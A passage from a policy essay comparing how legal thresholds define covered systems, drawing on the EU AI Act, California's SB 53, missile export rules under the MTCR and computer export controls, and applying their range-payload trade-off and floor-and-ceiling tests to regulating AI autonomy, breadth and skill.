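A legislature can avoid formulas by listing the relevant factors and letting an official weigh them case by case. The official can recognise that B is more dangerous than A without needing a unit to measure breadth, and can treat C differently depending on how many people rely on it. But developers find it hard to predict the result, and a dangerous model escapes regulation if nobody at the agency examines it. One response is to add a numerical threshold that settles the clear cases, as the EU AI Act does.

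The Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision as of July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it meets "any of the following conditions":

- It has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks.
- The Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

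The Act uses training compute only as a proxy for capability. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. An explanatory passage, the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, defines those capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

For the Commission's own decisions, Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the list is still the original one, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The criteria are:

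- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related figures such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without additional training, how well it can learn "new, distinct tasks", its autonomy, its scalability and its tools
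- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users.

EU law therefore already includes all three traits, in the criterion on benchmarks and evaluations, but the Act sets no level for any of them. The recital calls for an "overall assessment of the criteria", so no factor is essential and none has a fixed weight. The AI Act Service Desk says in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". The Commission could designate B because of its autonomy, and C because of its skill and a large number of users. A company that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reassess the model, giving its reasons.

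Passing the threshold of 10,000 business users has less effect than passing the compute threshold. It establishes only that the model's reach is high, and the Commission must still decide whether to designate the model. A 2023 compromise text, described in a note from the Council of the EU, gave the two numbers a more equal role by classifying models by thresholds for training compute and business users.

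Because the Act joins its two conditions with OR, the Commission can apply the rule to an efficient model that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. In principle, this closes the gap in compute thresholds that McCandlish's disclosure exposed. But someone has to notice the model first, since the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and neither happens automatically.

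### Compute and revenue in California

California's SB 53 joins its conditions with AND. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy from a database of AI legislation, builds up to the heaviest duties in steps:

1. A foundation model must be "all of the following": trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
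2. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
3. A frontier developer is one that has trained a frontier model or started to train one.
4. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

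A company with revenue of $400 million and a model trained with 10^27 operations would therefore escape the heavier duties. A company with revenue of $10 billion whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train would have no duties as a frontier developer. None of the conditions concerns a model's autonomy or skill. Autonomy appears in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This definition affects which dangers a developer must assess but doesn't determine which developers the law covers.

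Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but little about how dangerous its models are. The legislature seems to have understood this. In its findings, it says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but concedes that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. A revenue threshold is a defensible compromise for duties to write and publish documents, but it would be much harder to defend in a rule about which systems a company may build or release. The distinction may soon matter, because California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in November 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

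Before SB 53 passed, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concluded that thresholds based on training compute "should not be used alone". Besides the effect of better algorithms, it pointed out that compute does not measure how a company distributes a model or how many people adopt it, and that developers were shifting computation from training to running models. If lawmakers use compute at all, the report recommends it as an inexpensive first filter to find models that may deserve closer scrutiny.

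The report also cautions against the usual measures of company size. It notes that small companies such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build influential and risky models, while a size threshold might cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem, because a supermarket chain that has never trained a frontier model is not a frontier developer, but it does not address small companies with dangerous models.

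SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Because adding a required condition can only narrow a rule, the revenue test cannot bring in efficient models that fall below the compute threshold. The first filter that Bommasani and colleagues recommend has the same limit if regulators examine only the models that pass it. To cover efficient models, a law needs an alternative test that applies even when a model falls below the compute threshold, as the EU has.

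The choice between AND and OR also affects when a rule can start to apply. An AND rule on autonomy, breadth and skill cannot apply until a model has been tested for all three, whereas an OR rule that included compute could apply to the largest models before training began.

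## Trading one parameter against another in missile controls

Governments have applied an AND rule to missile exports since 1987, when the G7 countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement to limit the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. The MTCR now has 35 members. Its strictest controls apply to missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Governments have argued for decades about which missiles this rule covers, even though engineers know how range depends on payload, which ought to make the rule much easier to apply than one about AI traits.

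### Why 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres

The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) is a control list, an official set of technical definitions that determine which goods need an export licence. Category I, the more sensitive of its two categories, contains complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that meet both thresholds, along with major parts such as rocket stages and engines. Rockets for launching satellites count too, because nearly the same technology can deliver a warhead. The US needed about 18 months to persuade its partners to accept this, according to Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997).

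The 500 kg payload threshold comes from intelligence agencies' estimate of the least a country's first nuclear weapon would weigh, according to Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*. Bowen explains that the 300 km range threshold matched the most compact regions where countries might use nuclear missiles, mainly the Middle East. Wolfsthal adds that the founders modelled the thresholds on the Scud-B, a Soviet missile that was the most widely exported ballistic missile in history. The founders also had practical reasons for choosing 300 km. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, cites a Canadian government release that called it a "convenient, workable, and achievable" figure for export controls.

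The founders required both conditions because a missile that could not lift a crude nuclear warhead was of little use to a new nuclear state, however far it flew, and one that could lift it but flew only 50 km would reach few important targets. This reasoning no longer held once members began to worry about chemical and biological weapons, which fit on much smaller rockets. In 1993 they kept the two thresholds and added a rule against exporting any missile, listed or not, if a government judges that the buyer intends it for weapons of mass destruction.

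The MTCR Guidelines set "a strong presumption to deny" Category I exports, whatever the buyer says the missile is for. Governments may approve these exports only on rare occasions. The buyer's government must first give binding assurances, including a promise not to modify the item or pass it on without consent, and the seller's government must take responsibility for ensuring that the buyer keeps to the stated use. The Guidelines completely ban the export of factories for making Category I systems.

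But the Guidelines leave each decision to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement". The MTCR is not a treaty and has no inspectors. A member that reads the definition generously can go ahead with a sale, and the other members can only complain or use their own laws against the companies involved.

### Counting what a missile could do

The Annex defines range as the maximum distance a system can travel in stable flight with a full load of fuel. For a rocket, governments must assume the trajectory that takes it farthest. For a drone or cruise missile, they must assume a one-way trip at the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. They must also ignore operational restrictions and the limits of radio links, so a drone that could fly 1,000 km would have a range of 1,000 km even if its operators could control it only within 200 km.

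Payload is the total mass a system can carry or deliver, excluding what it uses to stay in flight. The Annex lists what counts for each kind of vehicle. For a cruise missile, this includes the explosives, the fuzes, any decoys or jammers that can be removed without weakening the structure, and the removable supports for the munitions. A seller therefore cannot get under 500 kg by weighing only the explosives.

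The Annex also contains a trade-off rule, a provision that counts what an item could do if its owner lowered one parameter to raise another. When governments review an export, they must "take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. A rocket's speed when its fuel runs out depends on how much of its mass was fuel:

speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel)

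If air resistance is negligible and the missile burns its fuel quickly, its greatest range is roughly the square of that speed divided by the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Suppose an invented missile weighs 1,200 kg empty, carries 2,250 kg of fuel and has an exhaust speed of 2,200 m/s. With an 800 kg payload, it weighs 4,250 kg with fuel and 2,000 kg without. It reaches 2,200 × ln(2.125) ≈ 1,658 m/s and flies about 280 km. The same calculation for other payloads gives these results:

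| Payload | Speed when the fuel runs out | Range | Meets both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 1,658 m/s | 280 km | No, the range is too short |
| 700 kg | 1,719 m/s | 301 km | Yes |
| 500 kg | 1,855 m/s | 351 km | Yes |
| 350 kg | 1,973 m/s | 397 km | No, the payload is too light |

A seller could advertise this missile with the figures in the first or last row and claim that it is outside Category I. Under the trade-off rule, it belongs in Category I because it meets both thresholds when carrying a payload of 500 kg or 700 kg.

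This is still an AND rule, which differs from multiplying range by payload. A system is in Category I if it can meet both thresholds with the same load. A smaller missile might carry 500 kg for 176 km, which meets the payload threshold, or 100 kg for 337 km, which meets the range threshold. It is not in Category I because it cannot meet both with any single load.

The formula is hard to apply to real missiles. The Nautilus Institute, a think tank, published an estimate that a naval missile-defence interceptor could carry 500 kg for 261 km. The analysis concluded that the interceptor might belong in Category I anyway, because the model was uncertain and a simple engine upgrade might be possible. It also warned that the new payload would shift the missile's centre of weight and could make it unstable. The trade-off rule does not specify how to handle such problems, or how large a margin of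 error to allow.

Category II covers some systems that the main definition leaves out, including any complete rocket or unmanned aircraft with a range of at least 300 km, whatever its payload. It would therefore cover the smaller missile. Exporters need a licence for these systems, but the strong presumption of denial applies only if the government judges that the buyer intends to use them to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

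Another Category II entry has no threshold for range or payload. It covers unmanned aircraft that have or can take an aerosol sprayer holding more than 20 litres and can fly either autonomously or under human control beyond the operator's sight. Both a small crop-spraying drone and a drone for spreading a chemical weapon could meet this definition. The Guidelines also require a catch-all control, which covers unlisted goods because of their expected use or user. Under this control, an exporter needs permission to sell an unlisted part if the government has warned that it may be for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

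### The M-11 and Pakistan

The best-known dispute over the trade-off concerned the M-11, a ballistic missile that China developed mainly for export. Its reported range was 280 km with an 800 kg payload. Wolfsthal reports that China considered the M-11 exempt because its range was below the 300 km threshold. The US replied that the missile would fly more than 300 km with a 500 kg payload.

The American reading was more faithful to the purpose of the rule. A country with a 500 kg nuclear warhead would put that warhead on the missile, not an 800 kg one. The history of the threshold also supports the American reading, because the founders modelled the rule on the Scud-B. Bowen gives that missile's range as 280 km, although Wolfsthal gives 300 km. If Bowen's figure is right, China's method of counting could have exempted the Scud-B.

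China promised the US in writing in February 1992 that it would follow the MTCR's rules. According to the Wisconsin Project's *China’s Missile Sales to Islamabad Worry Washington*, the US concluded in August 1993 that China had sent M-11 equipment and technology to Pakistan, though not necessarily complete missiles. The US imposed sanctions on ten Chinese firms and Pakistan's defence ministry. The sanctions halted $500 million of high-tech sales to China, according to The Independent.

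The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* notes that both violations the US found, in 1991 and 1993, involved Category II components. But the classification of the whole missile still mattered. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) explains that US law punished trade in listed parts if they contributed to a Category I missile. If the M-11 had been outside Category I, the case for sanctions over its parts would have been much weaker.

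On October 4, 1994, the US agreed to lift the sanctions, and China agreed to stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles with the "inherent capability" to carry 500 kg for 300 km. The State Department defined this as having enough energy to do so, regardless of the range and payload that the seller advertised or demonstrated. China's promise of a complete ban went further than the Guidelines, which set only a presumption of denial.

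The US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, described inherent capability more broadly, as covering any missile that could be modified to meet the thresholds (Scherr, 1994, *US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports*). The two versions can differ because replacing a heavy warhead with a light one uses energy the missile already has, whereas fitting a larger fuel tank adds energy. Without some limit on how much modification counts, Christopher's version could cover almost any rocket. The word "easily" in Aguirre's definition of autonomy creates the same problem.

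Wolfsthal doubted that the definition was the real source of the trouble. The analyst Yanping Chen had argued that China and the US would have avoided their disputes over definitions if China had helped negotiate the MTCR. Wolfsthal replied that China knew how the US read the rules when China promised to follow them, and that it worried less about missiles than about fighter aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover. He suggested that China may have sent the M-11 parts in response to a 1992 US decision to sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Even after the 1994 agreement, Chinese officials did not publicly admit that the M-11 met the definition. Wolfsthal's account is persuasive, and it suggests that a clear trade-off rule helps governments show that a sale broke the rules but does little to stop a country that wants to sell anyway.

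### The Black Shaheen and ranges just under the line

The next major dispute was between MTCR members. In 1998 France announced that it would sell the United Arab Emirates the Black Shaheen, an export version of the Storm Shadow air-launched cruise missile, which France and the UK had developed together. The aviation journalist Douglas Barrie had already reported that the proposed sale worried people within the MTCR because the missile might be in Category I.

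The disagreement was over which altitude to assume when calculating the missile's range. A jet-powered missile goes farther on the same fuel at high altitude, where the thinner air creates less drag. France and the UK calculated the range at sea level, although the missile actually followed a more efficient high-altitude path, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011), an article by the weapons analyst Jeffrey Lewis. Lewis also mentions reports that the manufacturer reduced the fuel load. US Air Force intelligence still put the range at more than 250 miles (about 400 km), but France went ahead with the sale.

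The French calculation was possible because the MTCR had never defined its two main terms. The Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes* reports that members defined them at a meeting in Warsaw in September 2002, 15 years after they began using the thresholds. The requirement to assume the most fuel-efficient flight path dates from that meeting. The US had pushed for the change, which the State Department said would help members resolve technical questions.

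The new definitions did not stop the sales. Lewis pieced together evidence that the UK agreed in about 2009 to supply Storm Shadow to Saudi Arabia, though neither government had confirmed it when he wrote. If he was right, the export was very hard to reconcile with a definition the UK had accepted seven years earlier. Lewis was also struck by how little the US objected. American companies had reason to resent this, since the rules kept Lockheed Martin from selling a competing missile.

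The definitions also allow makers to design missiles that fall just short of them. Russia and India advertised a range of 290 km for their BrahMos cruise missile, 10 km below the threshold in both categories. Lewis accepted that the missile complied with the rules but thought a buyer could easily extend its range. A Russian general, Anatoly Mazurkevich, had the same concern and told an Indian news agency that Russia was "not keen" to sell the missile to other countries.

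BrahMos is a harder case than the M-11. The owner of an M-11 could extend its range just by fitting a lighter warhead, which the trade-off rule plainly covers. Extending the range of BrahMos might require changes to the missile itself, and the Annex bases range on the system's "design characteristics". A maker can therefore stay under 300 km by fitting a smaller fuel tank, but not by telling customers to leave a large tank half empty. The distinction is sensible, but it offers little protection if a buyer can enlarge the tank after the sale.

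### Drones and the airspeed condition

The MTCR has always covered drones and excluded aircraft with a pilot on board. A fighter can easily carry 500 kg for 300 km, so the exclusion needed a justification. At the launch in 1987, a US official said that missiles achieve far more "speed and surprise" than aircraft, and that there was no feasible way to impose comparable controls on the aircraft market, where sales were worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

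By the 2010s, large drones resembled aircraft much more than missiles. They fly slowly, return to base and do many of the jobs of crewed planes. But some can carry 500 kg for 300 km, which puts them in Category I alongside ballistic missiles. As a result, Dent and Rumley (2025) write in *How Washington’s Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*, a Washington Institute article, the US sold its MQ-9 Reaper to only a few allies, and other partners turned to suppliers such as China. Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Egypt and Iraq all bought Chinese drones. China is not an MTCR member, so in these cases the rule seems to have shifted sales to China more than it limited which countries got drones.

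The US first tried to change the definition. It presented a paper to the other members in 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* describes its March 2018 proposal to move drones below a certain maximum speed into Category II. The proposal included a method for measuring a drone's speed, and it defined cruise missiles, which would have stayed under the old rule. The US had evidently learned from the Black Shaheen that a new threshold needs a standard method of measurement. But the MTCR makes changes only by consensus, and the members did not adopt the proposal.

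In July 2020 the US unilaterally began to treat selected Category I drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as if they were in Category II. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, this was partly to increase sales. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford 2020), a paper by an assistant secretary at the State Department, presented the change as a way of carrying out the presumption of denial rather than abandoning it.

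For the selected drones, the US in effect added speed to the existing conditions of payload and range, and the strictest treatment applied only to drones that met all three. This exempted from that treatment the slow surveillance and attack drones that American companies wanted to sell. Speed was still a reasonable condition to add, since a slow drone gives a defender more time to react, and speed was one of the founders' reasons for treating missiles as more dangerous than aircraft.

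The 2020 policy still distinguished slow drones from fast ones. In 2025 the US went further, announcing that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. An official said the aim was to make the US "the premier drone provider" instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China. The MTCR does not cover crewed aircraft, so a drone's range and payload no longer create a presumption against selling it.

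*A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, welcomes the US revision but argues that it should go further, because supplying better missiles and drones to selected partners would help the US compete with its rivals. The international text has not changed. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows that the EU still relied on the MTCR Annex of March 2024 when it updated its control list in November 2025. That Annex has no speed condition for drones. If another member country reads the text strictly, its exporters therefore face a presumption of denial for a drone that an American competitor may be free to sell.

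### Applying the missile rules to AI

The most useful idea for AI is to measure a system at its maximum capability rather than as the company sells it. Suppose a developer sells an agent that stops for human approval after every ten steps. If the developer or a customer can switch off this requirement, it resembles the limit that a radio link puts on a drone's range. A regulator following the MTCR's approach would ignore the approvals and test the agent without pauses, with good scaffolding and ample compute.

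An AI rule would have to specify the test conditions from the start. For missiles, the Annex specifies a standard atmosphere, no wind and a full tank. An AI rule could specify which tools a model gets, how long it may work and how many attempts it may make. Otherwise a developer could choose the conditions in which its product looks weakest, as France did with the Black Shaheen.

The trade-off rule also shows how to combine test results. A model might be most autonomous when specialised as a coding agent, and broadest when answering questions in a chat window. Combining the best score from each version would exaggerate what either can do, just as a missile cannot carry its maximum payload to its maximum range. A regulator should check whether any single version is strong in autonomy, breadth and skill together.

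Missile controls offer a precedent for covering scaffolding as well as models. Some crewed aircraft would meet the Category I thresholds if they flew without a pilot, so the Annex also puts software specially designed to operate them as drones, once converted, in Category I. Scaffolding similarly lets a passive model act autonomously. But much scaffolding is ordinary software that works with many models, so a rule this strict would probably cover a lot of harmless code.

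The analogy fails when a regulator tries to calculate the trade-off. An engineer who knows a rocket's mass, fuel and exhaust speed can estimate its range with any payload, and a lighter payload reliably extends that range up to a known limit. No equation predicts how much autonomy, if any, an AI system would gain if its developer gave up some breadth. Aguirre noted that the traits sometimes rise together, in which case there is no trade-off.

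An AI regulator would have to rely on tests instead, which give weaker evidence. The energy in a missile's fuel sets an upper limit on its range, even if nobody has flown it that far. An AI test shows only that a system can do at least as much as the testers got it to do. If the testers can't get it to complete a week of work unsupervised, a customer with better scaffolding may still succeed.

A model's maximum autonomy can also rise after a regulator has measured it, even if the model itself has not changed, because a programmer can release a better tool for it to use. A missile in storage gains range only if somebody rebuilds it. A regulator could allow for such increases by setting the threshold some margin below the level it considers dangerous. The founders of the MTCR could base their threshold on the weight of a crude nuclear warhead, but nobody has a comparable figure for how much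 autonomy makes an AI system dangerous, so both the threshold and the margin would be matters of judgement.

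## Choosing a measure in export controls on computers

The missile thresholds have stayed at 500 kg and 300 km since 1987, but thresholds for computers became outdated much faster. Between 1992 and 2002 the US raised its main one almost a thousandfold, from 195 to 190,000 on the same scale, and then abandoned the scale. This was partly because computers kept improving and partly because a computer has no single speed, so governments had to decide which kinds of speed to count.

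### From a list of machines to a formula

In 1949 the US and its allies set up CoCom, a committee that coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, reports that until the mid-1980s exporters needed approval to sell nearly any computer to a communist country. Mass production of personal computers made that rule unenforceable, and in January 1985 the US lifted controls on models such as the IBM PC-XT.

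In 1984 the US and Japan agreed to coordinate sales of the fastest computers, which they listed as about ten named models. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to think the decisions were arbitrary. In 1990 CoCom adopted a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which measures performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A year later the US and Japan dropped their list and applied strict safeguards to any computer that reached 195 MTOPS.

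CTP began with the number of operations each processor could complete per second. It counted whole-number operations as well as the floating-point arithmetic that scientists mostly use, and adjusted for word length, the number of binary digits (bits) in each number. The formula then combined the processors' ratings into one figure for the machine, with a small allowance for the connections inside it.

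US export controls rate computers by theoretical speed rather than by timing them on a test program. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that an export rating must be easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit. Observed speed does badly on all three, since better-tuned software can double a machine's speed on the same job. Manufacturers can also design machines to do well or badly on a known test. Theoretical speed is at least a firm upper limit, which Netlib's *Theoretical Peak Performance* describes as the speed a vendor is "guaranteed never to exceed". Its weakness is that some designs come much closer to their limit than others.

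### How fast the thresholds aged

From 1996 the US sorted countries into four tiers. These are the levels above which exporters needed a licence, with the figures from 1996 onwards applying to the tier that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan:

| Date of rule or announcement | Licence threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian users, 2,000 for military users |
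| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian users, 6,500 for military users |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

By early 1993 Silicon Graphics was building desktop workstations that exceeded the first threshold, and one of its employees complained to President Clinton about it. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. These desktops were thus at least 30 times as fast as the "supercomputer" of 1992.

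The separate thresholds for civilian and military users took into account both a machine's performance and who was buying it. This made sense in principle, because a weather service and a weapons laboratory pose different risks, but the US could not reliably tell where machines ended up. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe 16 IBM computers that Russia reportedly obtained by evading the licence rules and installed at a nuclear weapons centre. The US dropped the distinction between civilian and military users in 2000.

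### The floor and the ceiling

Goodman and colleagues wanted a repeatable way to choose the threshold, in place of periodic fights between industry and government. They proposed two tests.

The floor for a control threshold is the performance of the best computers that governments cannot control, or of the best that countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. A threshold below the floor burdens exporters without denying anyone a capability. The ceiling is the lowest performance above the floor that an important military application needs. A threshold above the ceiling leaves some computers powerful enough for that application uncontrolled.

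To find the floor, Goodman and colleagues looked at a machine's size and price, how many people owned one, whether dealers sold it, and whether owners could upgrade it themselves. Silicon Graphics had sold several thousand of its Challenge servers, partly through dealers, and an owner could add processors without the company finding out. The researchers judged that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after their release. This put the floor in mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, around three times the legal threshold.

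They set the ceiling by asking people who ran military applications for the smallest computer that would do the job. One group of research and development applications required at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational ones, including detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, required at least about 10,000. So in 1995 a workable threshold lay between roughly 5,000 and 7,000. The US then chose 7,000 for civilian buyers, but its threshold of 2,000 for military buyers was well below the floor.

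The gap between floor and ceiling was already closing. Goodman and colleagues expected the floor to reach 7,500 MTOPS by 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before 2000, passing the starting points of both groups. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power a given problem needs, so each application's minimum tends to fall. Only new and more demanding applications could reopen the gap. Some applications were already far below the 1995 floor. The F-22 fighter's designers, for example, used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS.

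Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded in a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, that the controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They struggled to find applications that were extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern, and impossible to run well on machines anyone could get.

The government used only half of this method. In August 2000 the president considered the floor, justifying the 28,000 MTOPS threshold on the grounds that computers rated at 26,000 would be widely available within months. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, objected that he had neglected the ceiling. The 1998 study had listed 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's report covered 22 of them and did not assess the consequences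 if other countries could run any of them. The figure of 172 overstates how many applications the threshold put within other countries' reach, because a program that ran on one machine might also have run on a slower one. Still, GAO was right that nobody can judge a threshold without knowing which military applications it would let other countries run.

### Clusters and new chips

GAO called the whole system "ineffective". Its larger complaint was that buyers could also exceed the threshold by joining ordinary computers into clusters, which divide a problem among many machines over a network. Each machine could be far below the threshold, so a buyer needed no licence for any of them. By 1999, engineers had built clusters from off-the-shelf parts with ratings of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold that the president set the following year.

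The rating of 70,000 probably overstates the clusters' performance, because CTP took little account of the time machines spend waiting for one another's results. Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, found that commodity clusters ran at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Goodman and colleagues had found in 1995 that clusters did well on problems that split into independent pieces, such as image analysis, and poorly on weather prediction, where the pieces constantly exchange data. Controls on single machines could therefore still restrict some applications. But Livermore also found that joining the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost, and universities around the world were teaching the necessary programming.

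Buyers could also upgrade a single machine after delivery. Someone could import a server with one processor and three empty slots without a licence, then fill the slots with processors that needed no licence either. GAO discussed a remedy called "end-user attainable performance", which would rate the server as if all four slots were full. This is close to the "inherent capability" that the US and China agreed on for missiles. The remedy would have closed the loophole for empty slots but not for clusters, since there is no obvious limit to how many computers a buyer can connect.

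Changes in chips had also made the formula less accurate. In the 1990s manufacturers added instructions for sound and video to cheap processors, so that these could do many operations at once on short numbers. CTP counted those operations, although they were of little use for simulating weapons. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this overstated the scientific ability of such machines by up to a factor of two. CTP arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, expensive machines that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and that weapons designers valued highly. Raising the threshold could not separate the two kinds of machine, because their ratings overlapped.

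### Adjusted Peak Performance

In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, agreed on a replacement called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The US adopted it in April 2006. The formula multiplies each processor's peak speed by a weight and adds up the results:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the number of floating-point additions and multiplications the processor can do each second, in trillions, counting only those on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the new threshold was 0.75 WT.

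Take the Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer. Each processor runs at 1.13 billion cycles a second and does 16 operations per cycle, so R is about 0.0181. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.0163 WT, and 64 such processors come to 1.04 WT, which is over the threshold. The Cray XT3 uses ordinary AMD processors that run at 2.6 billion cycles a second and do two operations per cycle, so each contributes 0.0052 × 0.3 = 0.00156 WT. The same AMD processors can also go into a cluster of four-processor servers:

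| System | Processors | Unweighted peak (teraflops) | APP (WT) | Over 0.75 WT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray X1E | 64 | 1.16 | 1.04 | Yes |
| Cray XT3 | 400 | 2.08 | 0.62 | No |
| Cray XT3 | 1,024 | 5.32 | 1.60 | Yes |
| Cluster joined by Ethernet | 1,024 | 5.32 | 0.006 | No |

The smaller XT3 has nearly twice the X1E's peak speed but falls below the threshold. For machines with only one kind of processor, the formula amounts to a threshold of about 0.83 teraflops for vector processors and 2.5 teraflops for non-vector processors.

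The weights are estimates of how much of its peak speed each design achieves in practice. Officials chose 0.9 after looking at benchmarks and applications they cared about, and they described 0.3 as a "rough approximation" of how other machines compared. APP thus reintroduces observed speed, but as an average for a class of machines, so an exporter can still calculate the rating from a data sheet. Officials wanted APP to identify special-order machines with the greatest military value. These machines were also the easiest to control, because manufacturers sold only a few hundred of the traditional kind a year.

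The cluster in the last row of the table has the same 1,024 processors as the larger XT3, but its APP is less than 1% of the level that would require a licence. This is because APP counts only the fastest computer in a group connected by a standard commercial network such as Ethernet. Chinese clusters already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security cited them when it explained the new threshold. In effect, officials accepted that clusters were below the floor and stopped trying to measure them.

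### Why an index ages

A formula like APP combines several properties into one number, and its weights reflect a judgment about which designs matter. In 2006, officials judged that military users needed 64-bit arithmetic and vector processors. They stopped counting operations on shorter numbers because they thought those operations only inflated the ratings of cheap chips.

Low-precision arithmetic then became very valuable to AI developers, because training a model mostly requires huge numbers of low-precision multiplications. AI chips therefore do these much faster than 64-bit arithmetic. HPCwire's *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word* notes that AI has blurred the meaning of FLOP, which supercomputer users traditionally took to mean a 64-bit operation. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however good it is for AI, and later controls on AI chips use a different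 measure.

Updating a threshold is fairly easy. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* records that Wassenaar members agreed in December 2009 to raise the APP threshold. Weights are harder to update because someone must first notice that the theory behind them is wrong. CTP lasted until 2006, although GAO had reported in 2000 that government and industry experts agreed it was no longer valid. Lawmakers who combined autonomy, breadth and skill into a weighted score would also risk keeping it after experts had rejected it. Separate thresholds for each trait also rest on a theory, but a regulator could correct one without changing how the others count.

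### Applying the two tests to AI

For an AI rule, the floor would be the ability of the best systems that a government cannot control. These include any model whose developer has published its parameters, since people can copy the files without limit. By the criteria Goodman and colleagues used for computers, such a model is about as uncontrollable as a product can be. It takes up no space and needs no dealer, and its users can upgrade it with scaffolding. It also becomes uncontrollable on the day of release rather than two years later. A government could still apply its rule to companies at home, but restricting abilities that anybody can download would prevent little harm.

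The ceiling would be set at the weakest system that could do a given harm. Evaluators could look for it much as the Stanford researchers did, by giving a dangerous task to weaker and weaker systems until none succeeds. The ceiling would be different for hacking a bank than for designing a virus, for example, so one threshold would probably not suit every danger. If it were measured in training compute, it would also fall as algorithms improved, as the minimum for military applications did.

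A combination rule has one advantage under the two tests. Suppose the best downloadable system scores 4 out of 10 for autonomy, 9 for breadth and 8 for skill, and a certain kind of attack requires at least 7 on all three. A threshold on breadth or skill alone cannot work, because the downloadable system already exceeds the level the attack requires. But its autonomy is still too low, so a rule covering only systems that score at least 7 on every trait would include those capable of the attack without trying to control the downloadable one. Better scaffolding for the downloadable system could close the autonomy gap.

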